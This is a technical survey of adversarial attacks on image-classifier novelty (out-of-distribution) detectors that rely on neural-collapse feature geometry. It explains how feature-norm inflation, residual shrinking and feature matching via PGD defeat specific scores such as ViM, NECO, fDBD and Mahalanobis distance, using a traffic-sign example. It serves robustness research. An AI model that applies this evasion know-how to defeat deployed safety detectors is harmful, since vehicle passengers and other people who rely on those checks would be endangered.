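# Adversarial attacks on novelty detectors that rely on neural-collapse feature geometry

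## Novelty detection, neural collapse and adversarial perturbations

A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, even when the input belongs to none of them. Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, adds a detector that uses the input, or what the classifier computes from it, to accept the input as familiar or reject it. Many detectors make this check geometrically. In a well-trained network, the features of images from one class cluster together, and the detector treats an image whose features lie away from every cluster as unfamiliar. An attacker who can alter the image slightly may be able to move its features into a cluster where they do not belong.

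*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with the example of a car that reads road signs. The car's classifier knows only signs, so when the camera picks up a mailbox, a separate detector rejects it. An attacker can change the image's colour values by amounts too small to notice, so that the detector accepts the mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the car brakes unnecessarily. The mailbox is only an illustration; the experiments used a German benchmark of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with textures, street scenes and everyday objects as the unfamiliar images. A change of one brightness level in 255 was enough to ruin the performance of several standard detectors.

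### From an image to a score

In a typical image classifier, all the layers except the last turn the image x into a feature vector h(x), a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer computes a score ⟨w_k, h(x)⟩ + b_k for each class k, where the weight vector w_k and the constant b_k are learned in training. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

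There is no "none of the above" in this. The probabilities add up to one over the known classes whatever the picture shows, and a network can put nearly all of that probability on "stop sign" for an ordinary mailbox that nobody has touched. A detector therefore computes a separate number, the detection score s(x), and compares it with a threshold τ:

accept x as familiar if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise reject it.

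*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) uses this form of the rule. Some other papers score unfamiliarity and flip the inequality, which is equivalent. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. Geometric scores measure where h(x) lies relative to the familiar classes. Most detectors of either type are "post-hoc", meaning they use a trained classifier without retraining it.

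Researchers usually report two numbers for a detector. The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. Suppose four familiar images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar image scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%.

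An AUROC below 50% means that unfamiliar images tend to score higher than familiar ones. If an attacker raises the scores of the four unfamiliar images to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, the familiar image scores higher in only 5 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC drops to 31%. The defender could not fix this by reversing the rule to reject high scores, because unaltered unfamiliar images still score low and the reversed detector would accept all of them.

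FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold τ is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A lower FPR95 is better. For example, if τ lets 190 of 200 familiar test images pass and 30 of 200 unfamiliar images also pass, the FPR95 is 15%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Chen and colleagues tested the largest softmax probability as a detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Without any attack, its AUROC was 91.6%, which sounds good, but its FPR95 was 51.7%, so it accepted about half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

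### Neural collapse

Much of the recent argument that position in feature space can reveal whether an input is familiar goes back to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Networks are often trained past the point where they classify every training image correctly, because the training loss can still fall. Papyan and colleagues tracked the feature vectors of the training images through this late phase in 480 models, covering seven image datasets and three families of network. The features kept moving towards the same highly regular arrangement.

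They named this neural collapse and described it with four properties. Here μ_k is the mean feature vector of class k, μ_G is the mean over all training images, and C is the number of classes. The arrows show what happens as training continues.

- NC1: each class shrinks to its mean. For every training image x of class k, h(x) → μ_k. Equivalently, the within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h(x) − μ_k)(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ, goes to zero.
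- NC2: seen from μ_G, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. For any two classes j and k, ‖μ_j − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0, and the cosine of the angle between μ_j − μ_G and μ_k − μ_G goes to −1/(C − 1).
- NC3: the last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means, so that w_k/‖w_k‖ − (μ_k − μ_G)/‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0.
- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the nearest class mean. The class with the largest ⟨w_k, h⟩ + b_k becomes the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

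The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Up to rotation and scaling, its C vectors are the columns of the matrix

M = √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − (1/C) 11ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of C ones. The odd-looking cosine comes from a short calculation. With equally large classes, the centred means add up to zero. Take C vectors of length one that add up to zero and suppose every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is then 0 = C + C(C − 1)c, which gives c = −1/(C − 1). Equal angles cannot be any wider than this, because a squared length cannot be negative.

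The angle between any two centred class means is 120 degrees for three classes and 109.5 degrees for four, as in a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees, and for a hundred classes the means are almost at right angles. The centred means of ten classes span only nine dimensions, while the feature space of ResNet-18, a small network common in these experiments, has 512. The part of a feature vector outside the subspace spanned by the class means is its residual, and several detectors use it to identify novel inputs.

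Collapse in this strict sense is a property of the training data. Papyan and colleagues found that the classifier increasingly agreed with the nearest-mean rule on test images, but they measured the shrinking of the classes only on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it on both, tracking the ratio of the scatter within classes to the spread between class means on five image datasets. The ratio often fell close to zero for training images but did not become negligible for test images in any setting they tried. More training data helped somewhat. Going from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images tightened the test clusters of a ResNet-18, although it also loosened the training clusters.

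Hui and colleagues also explain why we should not expect perfect collapse on new images. Their definition requires it for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten examples would need features that determine the best possible label for every unseen image.

The familiar images that a detector sees in use form a cloud around each class mean, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to accept most of that cloud. An attacker therefore only needs to land in the accepted part of the cloud, not exactly on μ_k.

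### Why unfamiliar inputs might land elsewhere

Neural collapse is useful for novelty detection even when it is incomplete. Liu and Qin point out that the pattern appears early in training, long before the loss approaches zero. They therefore expect the features of familiar images to point along the weight vector of their class, since NC1 and NC3 together imply that h(x) − μ_G approaches a multiple of w_k. They also expect these features to lie far from the origin, because forming an ETF requires space. Unfamiliar images took no part in training, so their features have not been pushed toward either property.

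Liu and Qin tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as unfamiliar inputs. Features of the CIFAR-10 images aligned better with the weight vectors than features of the SVHN images. By epoch 50, a detector combining direction and length reached an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, add a fifth property to the four. As training proceeds, the mean feature vector of an unfamiliar dataset turns towards a right angle with every class mean:

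cosine of the angle between μ_k and μ_OOD → 0 for every class k.

They observed this for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network design borrowed from language models), both trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. After collapse, the centred training features occupy a small subspace and lie at a roughly constant distance from its centre, so the angle between a new feature vector and that subspace should help identify unfamiliar inputs. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the collapsed geometry as its reference for detecting anomalous inputs.

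This reasoning works on ordinary test sets, and the detectors built on it are competitive. But NECO's fifth property concerns an average. The mean of ten thousand unfamiliar feature vectors can be perpendicular to every class mean while some individual vectors lie very close to one. Training also moved the mailbox neither towards the stop signs nor away from them, and h(x) is defined for every image, including images built to produce a particular value. The assumption that tighter clusters improve detection is also disputed. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a training term that forces classes to be compact made OOD detection worse.

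### Small changes and how attackers find them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, chosen to cause an error and small enough to leave the meaning of the picture alone. To make "small" precise, researchers set a perturbation budget ε. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the allowed changes are

B(x, ε) = all δ such that no entry of δ exceeds ε in size and x + δ is still a valid image.

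Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the pixel range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers. Each change has little effect alone, so the attack relies on coordinating thousands of them.

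The standard way to coordinate them is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let J(x) be whatever quantity the attacker wants to raise. Starting from the original image or a random point near it, PGD repeats the update

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t)) ).

The gradient ∇J(x_t) shows whether brightening or darkening each colour value would raise J. Using only its sign moves every value by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back within those limits. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses common settings, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 each. Without Π, those steps could change a colour value by up to 20/255, which exceeds the budget.

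In the most familiar version of PGD, J is the classifier's loss on the correct class, so raising J pushes the prediction away from that class. A targeted version lowers the loss on a class the attacker picks, such as "stop sign".

PGD uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the white-box attacker is strictly stronger. They and Chen and colleagues both test white-box attacks, so their results describe a determined and well-informed attacker. The danger may be smaller for a system that keeps its model secret.

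### What an attack is aimed at

Perturbing the mailbox so that the detector accepts it is an outlier attack. The reverse also exists. In an inlier attack someone perturbs a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car, having discarded the sign as unknown, fails to stop. Chen and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to consider inlier attacks on OOD detectors. In terms of the score the two are mirror images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, write them as

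inlier attack: choose δ within the budget to make s(x + δ) as low as possible, for a familiar x;

outlier attack: choose δ within the budget to make s(x + δ) as high as possible, for an unfamiliar x.

Stoica and colleagues report that some existing detectors resist attacks in one direction but not the other, so testing only one direction can be misleading. They also report that current detectors in general are highly susceptible to attacks.

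Attacks also differ in what they optimise, which makes the literature hard to compare. A classifier-directed attack targets only the class prediction, not the detector. A score-directed attack replaces the loss J with the detection score and follows the gradient of that score (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Data*). In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defence in full and designs the attack around all of its parts.

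Lorenz and colleagues ran classifier-directed attacks against 16 post-hoc detectors. They perturbed familiar images until the classifier got them wrong, then checked whether the detectors flagged them, and judged all 16 inadequate. Chen and colleagues argue instead that a good detector should accept such images, because a slightly perturbed photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. They ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, and their detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the perturbed images. They take this as support for their view, but it is weak support, because a low flagging rate does not show that detectors should accept these images. The same result may count as success in one paper and failure in another, so a claim that a detector is "robust" means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was supposed to reject.

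Detecting an attack aimed at the classifier is a modest achievement. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), an attack with a budget of 8/255 raised confidence in the wrong class so much that softmax confidence ranked clean and attacked images almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 2.3%. A feature-distance score reached 88% on the same images, but the attack was not designed to evade that score, and the paper itself calls detection under such conditions weak evidence.

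The same work also tested a detection score based on how stable the classifier's decision is, and added a term to the attack for fooling that score. As the term's weight increased, detection collapsed, but the attack also mostly stopped fooling the classifier. At the highest weight reported, only 9% of attacks at 8/255 still succeeded against the classifier. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports a case without this trade-off. A feature-distance detector flagged every attack image until the attack took the detector into account, after which the images got past it and fooled the classifier as often as before. These perturbations are large and plainly visible, so the result is not evidence about budgets like 8/255. It does show that a perfect detection rate can depend heavily on the attacker not accounting for the detector.

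An outlier attack is in some ways easier. A mailbox doesn't belong to any road-sign class, so the attacker has no correct prediction to overturn. The attacker only needs to raise the detector's score to get the image accepted, unless they want a particular reaction, such as braking, in which case they must also steer the predicted class.

### Robust detection error

Chen and colleagues put these pieces together in a formal definition. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q that of unfamiliar ones, and let the detector G output 1 to accept and 0 to reject. Without an attacker, the detection error is the average of two rates: how often G rejects a familiar input and how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. With an attacker, each input counts as an error if any allowed perturbation produces one:

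robust error = ½ · ( E over x from P of max_δ 1{G(x + δ) = 0} + E over x from Q of max_δ 1{G(x + δ) = 1} ).

Here E is the average over inputs, 1{…} is one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise, and each maximum is taken over a set Ω(x) of perturbations that preserve the meaning of x. For images, Chen and colleagues use the budget B(x, ε) as Ω(x). Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a separate δ for each image.

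Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5 of 100 stop signs and wrongly accepts 10 of 100 mailboxes. Its ordinary error is ½ · (0.05 + 0.10) = 7.5%. Suppose also that for 12 of the stop signs some allowed perturbation leads to rejection, and that for 70 of the mailboxes some allowed perturbation leads to acceptance. The robust error is then ½ · (0.12 + 0.70) = 41%. The robust error can never be lower than the ordinary error, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged.

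A detector that accepts every input has an error of 50%, with or without an attacker. Chen and colleagues report the error at the most favourable threshold, so their figures never exceed 50%, even when the attack has completely reversed a detector's ranking.

There are too many possible perturbations to compute the maximum in this formula by checking each one, so researchers run an attack such as PGD and count how often it succeeds. Each success is a real error, but the attack can fail on inputs where another perturbation would have succeeded, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true robust error. A weak attack misses more of these errors and makes the detector look more robust than it is.

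## What geometric scores measure and which feature changes defeat them

A geometric score depends on the image only through its feature vector h = h(x). The other ingredients, such as the class means and the weights of the last layer, stay fixed after training. An attacker who wants an unfamiliar image accepted therefore has to change h, and the formula of the score determines which changes help. Three of them cover most cases:

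- Inflating the norm means multiplying h by a number greater than one. The vector gets longer and keeps its direction.
- Shrinking the residual means reducing the part of h outside the subspace of the class means.
- Moving toward a class mean brings h close to some μ_k, which changes length, direction and residual together.

Finding pixel changes that produce the desired h is a separate problem.

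A small example helps to compare the scores. Take three classes with features in three dimensions. The class means have length one and lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of the first two coordinates:

μ_1 = (1, 0, 0), μ_2 = (−0.5, 0.87, 0), μ_3 = (−0.5, −0.87, 0).

The class means add up to zero, so the overall mean μ_G is the origin. The third coordinate of any vector is its residual. Let each weight vector w_k equal μ_k, and suppose the mailbox has the feature vector h = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4). Its norm is √0.26 ≈ 0.51, its residual is 0.4, and its distance to the nearest class mean, μ_1, is 0.81, so it looks unfamiliar by all three measures.

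### Feature norm

The simplest geometric score is the length of the feature vector:

s(x) = ‖h‖.

*Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses this norm together with three cosines. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) builds a detector on the fact that familiar images tend to get longer feature vectors, but notes that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can also activate a network's filters. *BootOOD* (2025) trains the network to give synthetic unfamiliar features a smaller norm.

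Increasing the norm is enough to defeat this score. Doubling the mailbox's vector gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), whose norm of 1.02 is slightly larger than a class mean's. The vector's direction is as wrong as before, and its distance from μ_1 has grown to 0.92.

### Distance to class means and training features

The nearest-mean score follows directly from the picture of tight clusters:

s(x) = −min_k ‖h − μ_k‖.

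Increasing the norm helps little here, because a vector that is too long overshoots the cluster. Shrinking the residual helps only in part. The squared distance from the mailbox to μ_1 is 0.66, of which 0.50 lies in the plane and 0.16 comes from the residual. Removing the residual entirely would only reduce the distance from 0.81 to 0.71, so the attacker has to move the feature toward a class mean.

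Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compare an image with individual training images instead of class means. They first scale every feature vector to unit length, z = h/‖h‖, and then use

s(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is the k-th closest training feature. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, and on a ResNet-18 it lowered the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets to 29.2%, from 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, which is explained below.

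Because of the scaling, inflating the norm does not change the nearest-neighbour score. The attacker has to match the direction of some group of training features, but only approximately. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes a "Geometric Blind Spot" of ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. If an unfamiliar vector equals a familiar one plus a small residual, the distance between them is also small, and the detector accepts the unfamiliar vector. For instance, the vector (1, 0, 0.1) lies only 0.1 from μ_1. If familiar features typically scatter by 0.1 or more around their mean, distance alone cannot distinguish this vector from them.

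### Residual and subspace scores

Another family of scores measures whether h lies in the right subspace, without requiring it to be near any particular cluster. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first shift the origin so that each class score becomes a plain inner product with the feature vector. They then take the directions in which the training features are largest, the principal subspace P, and split the vector into a part inside P and a residual h_⊥. The residual score is

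s(x) = −‖h_⊥‖.

Shrinking the residual obviously defeats it. Inflating the norm makes matters worse for the attacker, since the residual grows with everything else.

The residual score also treats all positions inside the subspace alike. Consider the vector (0.5, 0.87, 0), which points midway between μ_1 and μ_2. It has a norm of 1 and no residual, yet it is a full unit away from both means. Wang and colleagues recognised that the residual carries no information about individual classes, and their ViM score adds the class scores l_1, …, l_C. In its simplest equivalent form, with higher values meaning more familiar, it is

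s(x) = ln(e^(l_1) + … + e^(l_C)) − α‖h_⊥‖.

The constant α is the average highest class score on training images divided by their average residual norm, so that the two terms have comparable sizes.

An attacker can defeat ViM by shrinking the residual and then inflating the feature norm, without bringing h close to a class mean. The order matters because inflating the norm, measured from the shifted origin, multiplies every class score and the residual by the same factor. If α‖h_⊥‖ exceeds the highest class score, inflation raises this penalty by more than it raises any class score, and the image looks even less familiar. Once the residual is small enough, inflation makes the image look more familiar.

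NECO avoids part of this problem by using a proportion. Ben Ammar and colleagues project h onto the leading directions of the familiar training features and divide by the full norm:

s(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P here stands for the projection. A familiar image should score near 1. The mailbox scores 0.316/0.510 = 0.62, and doubling its vector leaves the ratio at 0.62. If the attacker instead cuts the residual from 0.4 to 0.03, the ratio rises to 0.996. Nothing else about the vector needs fixing, so shrinking the residual defeats the ratio alone. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the highest class score. This improves calibration and brings in class information, but it also makes the score depend on length again, so inflation can help there.

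EPA turns the same proportion into an angle. Zhang and colleagues shift the origin in the same way as ViM and compute the principal angle between the feature vector and the familiar subspace,

θ(x) = arccos(‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖),

and then add the entropy H of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes:

EPA(x) = βθ(x) + H(x).

β is a scaling factor computed from the training set, and a higher score means the input is less familiar. For the mailbox, θ is 51.7 degrees, and 5.4 degrees with the residual at 0.03. The attack must also lower the entropy term. Inflation can do this by making the softmax more confident, provided one class already scores highest, but it cannot break a tie at the exact midpoint between two classes. Across three ImageNet networks and four unfamiliar datasets, the angle alone averaged an AUROC of 90.9%, and the angle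 and entropy together averaged 92.7%.

The full title of the EPA paper calls the detector "robust". Zhang and colleagues mean that it performs consistently across models and datasets, not that it resists attack.

How much residual an attacker can remove depends on the network. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted features from a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, in which the network also sees auxiliary unfamiliar images and learns to spread its class probabilities evenly on them. The features of SVHN images, which the network had not seen, lay almost in the same subspace as the familiar features, so an attacker would have little residual to shrink. This seems to conflict with the fifth property that Ben Ammar and colleagues reported, although their networks had ordinary training and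 their property concerns the average unfamiliar feature. In response, Wu and colleagues added a training term that pushes the features of auxiliary images to right angles with every weight vector.

The residual of a familiar image also has some structure. *CORE* (2026) computes an average residual direction for each class and measures how closely new residuals align with it. Familiar images aligned better than unfamiliar ones on all five networks. The difference in average cosine ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 for the convolutional networks and was 0.27 and 0.33 for the two transformers. Shrinking a residual does not change its direction, so an attacker would also have to rotate it to fool a detector that checks direction.

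### Alignment and decision boundaries

The 2023 score of Liu and Qin combines alignment with the weight vector and feature length. If c is the predicted class, the score is

s(x) = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖_1,

where ‖h‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h. They choose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using random noise images as stand-ins for unfamiliar data.

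The cosine cannot exceed 1, but the norm term has no upper limit, so inflating the vector can make up for poor alignment if α is large enough. With α = 0.1, a vector at μ_1 scores 1.1 and the mailbox scores 0.59 + 0.08 = 0.67. Multiplying the mailbox's vector by about 6.4 raises its score to 1.1. With α = 0.0001, the attacker would need a factor of more than 5,000, so improving the alignment is the only realistic way to match the score at μ_1.

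Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure how far h would have to move before the classifier changed its mind. Their detector, fDBD, starts from the distance to the boundary between the predicted class p and another class c:

D_c(h) = |⟨w_p − w_c, h⟩ + b_p − b_c| / ‖w_p − w_c‖.

The score is the average of D_c(h)/‖h − μ_G‖ over all the other classes. The paper reports that features far from the training mean also tend to be far from the boundaries, so without the division, increasing a feature's norm would be an easy way to make a novel input score as familiar.

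On a fully collapsed network, fDBD reduces to an angle. The weight vectors then have equal length and add up to zero, so summing w_p − w_c over the other classes gives C·w_p. The decision boundaries all pass through μ_G. The average distance is therefore a constant times ⟨w_p, h − μ_G⟩, and dividing by ‖h − μ_G‖ leaves only the cosine between w_p and h − μ_G. So fDBD and the alignment term of the 2023 score would rank images identically despite their different formulas, and the same change in feature direction would defeat both.

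The table applies the three changes to the mailbox. The acceptance limits are arbitrary but would be reasonable for moderately tight clusters. The row for unit-length vectors stands in for the nearest-neighbour score, assuming each training feature equals its class mean.

| Quantity | Accept if | Original (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | Norm doubled (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) | Residual cut (0.3, 0.1, 0.03) | Moved to cluster (0.95, 0.02, 0.03) |
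|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | at least 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Residual | at most 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Projection ratio | at least 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |
| Distance to μ_1 | at most 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Distance to μ_1 at unit length | at most 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Cosine with w_1 | at least 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
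| fDBD | at least 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Only moving the vector into the cluster passes every row. Doubling the vector fixes only the norm. Removing the residual also fixes the ratio, but leaves the norm too small and the distance too large. It nearly fixes the direction, because the part of the mailbox's vector in the plane, (0.3, 0.1), already points within 19 degrees of μ_1. The direction would improve much less if that part pointed between two classes.

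### Mahalanobis distance and a nearly singular covariance

All the distances so far count a deviation equally in every direction. In 2018 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that weighs each deviation by how unusual it is. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k and the resulting score are

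d_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k), s(x) = −min_k d_k(h).

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance Σ_W, which neural collapse drives towards zero, and the score uses its inverse. To see the effect, let λ_i be the variance of the familiar features along the i-th principal direction of the cloud, and let y_i be the deviation of h from μ_k along it. Then

d_k(h) = y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + … .

If familiar features hardly vary in a direction, its λ_i is tiny, so even a small deviation in that direction adds a lot to the score. A covariance matrix with some variances close to zero is nearly singular, which makes it hard to invert accurately.

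Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how much the detector's success depends on low-variance directions by splitting the 512 directions of a ResNet's feature space into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, and SVHN supplied the unfamiliar images. The top nine directions alone gave an AUROC of 88.1%, while the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly above the 93.9% for the full distance. Fitting a single Gaussian to all classes, without labels, also gave 93.9%. So the score's advantage came mostly from directions that carry little information about an image's class. An attack that only pushes the image toward a class won't necessarily correct the features along those directions.

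This does not hold for every kind of unfamiliar image. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different objects, as the unfamiliar data. The 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets. The rest did not, but contributed so much to the total that they drowned out the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the entire training set:

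relative distance = d_k(h) − d_0(h), with d_0(h) = (h − μ_G)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_G),

where Σ_0 is the covariance of all training features without regard to class. As before, the smallest value over the classes decides. In the directions where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. The AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

Now give the three-class example a nearly singular covariance: a variance of 0.01 for each coordinate in the plane, and 0.0001 off it. Familiar features then typically deviate by 0.1 in each direction of the plane, but only by 0.01 in the third coordinate. For the original mailbox,

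d_1 = (0.7² + 0.1²)/0.01 + 0.4²/0.0001 = 50 + 1,600 = 1,650.

Moving the vector to (0.95, 0.02, 0.03) reduces this to

d_1 = (0.05² + 0.02²)/0.01 + 0.03²/0.0001 = 0.29 + 9 = 9.29.

The squared distance has dropped a lot, but it is still above about 7.8, the value below which 95% of familiar features fall in a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The detector therefore still rejects the image, even though the vector passed every row of the table. Nearly all of the remaining distance comes from the residual, which the attacker has to cut from 0.03 to about 0.027 to get below 7.8.

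The same covariance also explains why Mahalanobis distance detects the change that nearest-neighbour distance misses. The vector (1, 0, 0.1) is only 0.1 from μ_1 in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100. A residual detector, though simpler, would be stricter still if its limit were fitted to these tighter clusters. It would reject any vector with a residual above 0.0196, including one with a residual of 0.027 that the Mahalanobis detector would accept.

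In the relative version, the off-plane residual cancels exactly, because the class means do not differ in that coordinate and its variance is therefore the same in Σ and Σ_0. The attacker can leave the residual at 0.4 and move only within the plane, to (0.95, 0.02, 0.4). The relative distance is then about −1.5, below the 95% limit of roughly 4. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) nevertheless reports an AUROC under attack of 72% for the relative version and 41% for the plain one, so the relative version was harder to attack even though it requires fewer feature changes. The number of feature changes an attack needs is evidently not enough to predict how hard it is to produce them from pixels.

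Shortening a feature vector tends to make an image look more familiar under Mahalanobis distance, the opposite of its effect on the norm score. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied a large ImageNet transformer on which the Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in a difficult test set. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the vectors of unfamiliar images and improved when they lengthened them. An attacker would therefore want to shrink the norm. In the three-class example, shrinking h to zero would reduce the squared distance from 1,650 to 100. That is not enough for the input to pass as familiar, but in real networks the norms vary strongly within and between classes, which makes the shared covariance a poor fit.

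Scaling all features to unit length before computing the means and covariance improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. It also stops attacks that change only the length of the feature vector h, because multiplying h by a positive number no longer changes the score.

*MahaVar* starts from these unit-length features and adds the variance of the distances to the class means. A familiar image is close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar image tends to be far from all of them. With the example's covariance and no scaling to unit length, the variance of the mailbox's three squared distances is about 2,000, compared with 20,000 for a vector exactly at μ_1. Moving the mailbox to (0.95, 0.02, 0.03) raises it to about 18,000. This takes the attacker almost no extra effort, because moving toward one corner of the triangle also means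 moving away from the other two.

### What happens at a class mean

Suppose an attacker places h exactly on μ_k in a collapsed network. The Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances to class k are then zero, the nearest training features surround h, the residual is negligible, and the projection ratio is close to 1. By NC3, h points along w_k, which maximises the alignment score and, under full collapse, fDBD. Its norm and class scores are those of a typical familiar image, so the norm score, ViM and the entropy term in EPA do not flag it either. The residual direction that CORE measures also matches that of class k, because μ_k contains the class's average residual. Combining several of these scores makes the detector harder to fool with a partial change, but does not help when h lies exactly on μ_k.

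An attacker could also copy the features of a familiar image. If a perturbed image of a mailbox has the same feature vector as an image of a stop sign that the detector accepts, every score computed from that vector alone is the same for both images, so a detector that uses only such scores can't accept the stop sign and reject the mailbox.

Copying a real image's features can be safer for the attacker than aiming for the mean. If familiar features are Gaussian in 512 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 512, and 95% fall below about 566. A detector could therefore reject a vector at distance zero as abnormally close. None of the scores above does so, because they all rate closer vectors as more familiar. A detector can also use other layers of the network, as Lee and colleagues did in the full version of their method. The attacker would then have to match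 the earlier layers too, because matching the second-to-last layer does not guarantee this.

Tighter clusters reduce the attacker's margin for error. In the three-class example, the largest residual that passes the Mahalanobis test is proportional to the typical off-plane deviation of familiar features. If that deviation fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit would fall from 0.027 to 0.0027, and the attacker would have to position the vector ten times more precisely. But a feature exactly at μ_1 would still have a squared distance of zero, so it would pass the test however tight the clusters were.

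## How a small input change is found that moves the features

A feature vector that lies well inside a class cluster passes every one of these scores, but an attacker can't edit features directly. Only the pixels are open to change, and no formula says which pixels produce a given feature vector, so the attacker has to search. There are two common ways to set up the search:

score-directed: maximise s(x + δ) over all δ in B(x, ε);

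feature matching: minimise ‖h(x + δ) − μ_k‖² over all δ in B(x, ε).

An attacker needs the detector's formula to optimize its score directly. Moving the features h toward a target point inside a cluster requires only the network and that point, and it works against any score that depends only on h. For the nearest-mean score with the class k held fixed, the two methods solve the same problem.

Either search can use PGD to raise the score or lower the distance. Attackers usually run it for ten to a thousand steps and keep the best image found. Feature matching also needs a target class k. An attacker who wants the car to brake for the mailbox must set k to "stop sign". An attacker who only wants the mailbox accepted can try every class, with several random starts for each.

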